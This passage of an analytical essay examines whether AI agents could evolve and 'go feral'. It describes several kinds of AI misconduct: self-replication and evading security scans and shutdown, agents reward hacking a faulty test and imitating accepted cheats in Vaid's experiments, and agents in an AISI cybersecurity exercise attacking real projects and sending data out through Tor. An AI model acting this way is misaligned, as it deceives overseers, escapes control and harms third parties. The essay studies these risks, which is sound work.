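Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that even breeders might lose control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers have bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect who controls the animals' reproduction. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it deceive people and escape. The researchers add that a harmful replicator need not be intelligent, since the rabies virus has no brain but still manipulates mammals.

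Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them any harder to control. He is right that ability doesn't give a system a motive. But agents that write software and operate computers, unlike chess programs, are getting better at the skills they would need to escape human control.

The two sides also disagree about how close today's methods come to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, so people are still the breeders. Müller and colleagues also say that thousands of users copying and altering openly available models look more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry compares those users to medieval farmers, who were breeders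 even though they had no central plan. He adds that breeders with different tastes should produce different kinds of AI, as they did with dogs. This is a good reason not to expect every AI to turn out selfish, but the argument is weaker for traits that help with almost any job. Users with different tastes might still all prefer agents that keep working when something interrupts them.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't use it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They want assessments to cover both the model and the whole system around it.

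Both sides fear what Boudry and Friederich call "going feral", in which an AI copies itself without supervision, passes on its differences and competes with other copies for computing time or money. Boudry and Friederich concede that this could gravely endanger human societies, because selection would then favour whatever kept an AI running, including resistance to being switched off.

Trying to remove feral AIs could make them harder to remove. Suppose there are a million copies, and 100 of them carry an inherited change that helps them avoid a security scan. Each scan deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. The evasive share rises from 0.01% to about 0.5% after one scan, 20% after two and 93% after three. If all the survivors multiply at the same rate between scans, these percentages stay the same while the population recovers. Bacteria become resistant to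 antibiotics in a similar way. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be complete. But if all the copies were identical, none would be better at evading scans, and digital copying can be very accurate.

Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but answers that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs as well as people. This is reassuring only if the domesticated AIs can be trusted and are capable enough to defeat the feral ones.

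In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, or by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Natural selection also requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect their reproductive success. Still, an AI that can already copy itself faces one less obstacle to going feral.

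Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, we should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precautions can also kill people. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they disagree more about how near the danger is than about what to do.

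### A task, a pattern or a drive

An AI might acquire lasting aims without evolving at all, for instance through training. Harmful behaviour alone doesn't show that it has, because a single harmful act can have several explanations. We can sometimes tell them apart by changing the circumstances:

| Explanation | What we should expect |
|---|---|
| The AI is pursuing a task that someone assigned | The behaviour stops when the task ends or when harm no longer helps |
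| The AI is imitating human writing or examples in front of it | The behaviour changes when the story or the examples change |
| The AI has a lasting drive | The behaviour returns in unrelated tasks, even when it gets in their way |

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides unusually good evidence of this kind, from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program, but one of its tests contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

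In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In a later one, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat.

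Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

The agents were pursuing an assigned task, since cheating was the only way to pass every test. They were also imitating their teammates. Some wrote that the approach seemed acceptable based on past records, and the agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was marked as accepted. Vaid suggests that they treat acceptance as permission, partly because models learn human conformity from human text. But the agents could also find a working method in the record, which may be why many copied rejected cheats too.

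A drive to cheat doesn't explain the results well. Agents with such a drive should have cheated more often when alone, and a message from a colleague shouldn't have stopped them so easily. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheater, but only 12 did after one warning and only 2 after two warnings. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

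The habit of cheating persisted somewhat, but mostly within a single conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### Why imitation is not yet natural selection

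Cheating spread through Vaid's networks as agents picked it up from one another. The models stayed the same throughout, nobody removed the honest agents, and agents that cheated left no more successors than those that didn't. In the token market, by contrast, individual agents never changed their instructions, and the population changed because some went bankrupt and others left descendants.

We could treat the cheats themselves as the population, since they differ and agents imitate some more than others. But this would be a marginal Darwinian case at best, because heredity was weak. Agents tended to copy the idea of a cheat but write their own code, and new agents mostly didn't inherit the habit.

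Selection among AI agents could easily be made stronger. A company might keep the agents with the most accepted work, reuse their prompts and stored notes, and train its next model on their output. If its checks accepted cheating, cheating would be both rewarded and inherited. Selection in the arithmetic markets needed only copying, small changes and bankruptcy. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that entered a shared memory or a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

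### An attack during a test

A more serious case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 28 July 2026, its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent working on a cybersecurity exercise had proposed a malicious change to a real, public software project. AISI stopped the related tests, for which it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour to measure what the models could do without them.

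AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, according to the institute's count, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

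The simplest explanation is that the model pursued its assigned task in a harmful way, since the exercise was about breaking into systems and the attack was a way to get further with it. Imitation may have contributed, because the training data of models includes many accounts of hackers who trick the people in charge of software. Boudry thinks imitation explains most apparent malice in language models. But 122 runs of one exercise can't show that the model has a lasting drive. To show that, it would have to keep attacking people when its task gave it no reason to.

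An AI might also attack a real target because it thinks the target is part of the exercise. Anthropic found four other incidents, in tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude could therefore have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts from its records for similar cases and found no others as severe.

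AI systems could have drives of their own even though none has been proven. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures. Such tests could also miss a drive that seldom affected behaviour or that a model concealed.

### Do goals need evolution?

Boudry holds that a desire for survival or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. His claim is about such drives, and he accepts that AI has narrower goals. Those goals can still lead to a lot of harm. An agent that attacks a stranger's project to get through an exercise is choosing actions for their results, and it can do this without having evolved. The broader claim that dangerous goals require evolution is therefore wrong.

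His claim about drives fits the evidence better. In Vaid's experiments, cheating depended heavily on what agents had just read, and AISI's results don't show an aim that lasted beyond the exercise. The chatbot in Hinton's example, which copied itself to avoid replacement, was also following instructions to pursue one goal at all costs. So far, assigned tasks and imitation can explain all of this behavior without a survival instinct.

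The claim that this would take thousands of generations is more doubtful. Animals needed a long time because selection had to build their motives, and the brains that produce them, almost from nothing. A language model can already write as a tyrant or a miser. The arithmetic agents became silent after so few replacements because the model could already be silent, and selection only had to favour prompts containing that instruction. If ruthless agents won more business, selection might make a ruthless character common just as quickly, though the markets did not test this. Such a character might also be easy to remove by rewriting the prompt, unless the AI had gone feral.

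### Why this says little about aliens

Boudry and Friederich think that aliens who evolved could plausibly share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power, unless they had left their evolutionary origins behind. Experiments on AI can't test this, because the models learned from human writing, and people chose their tasks and the criteria for success. When the models follow a group or cut corners to pass a test, they may be repeating human habits, so they are not an independent example of how minds develop. Bonobos and octopuses are better evidence about what natural selection does to minds, although they also evolved on Earth.

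Even a feral AI that became selfish would have started from human text and engineering. It would show that selection can make such a system selfish, but not how often evolution elsewhere produces selfish minds.

The experiments have a little more bearing on machine civilisations. Rees and Livio expect posthuman evolution to proceed without natural selection, but a few simple rules in the arithmetic markets subjected machine minds to selection again. Alien machines that copied one another and competed for resources might acquire drives that their makers never had. That would depend on how accurately they copied themselves and who, if anyone, controlled the copying, which we cannot learn from experiments on our own machines.
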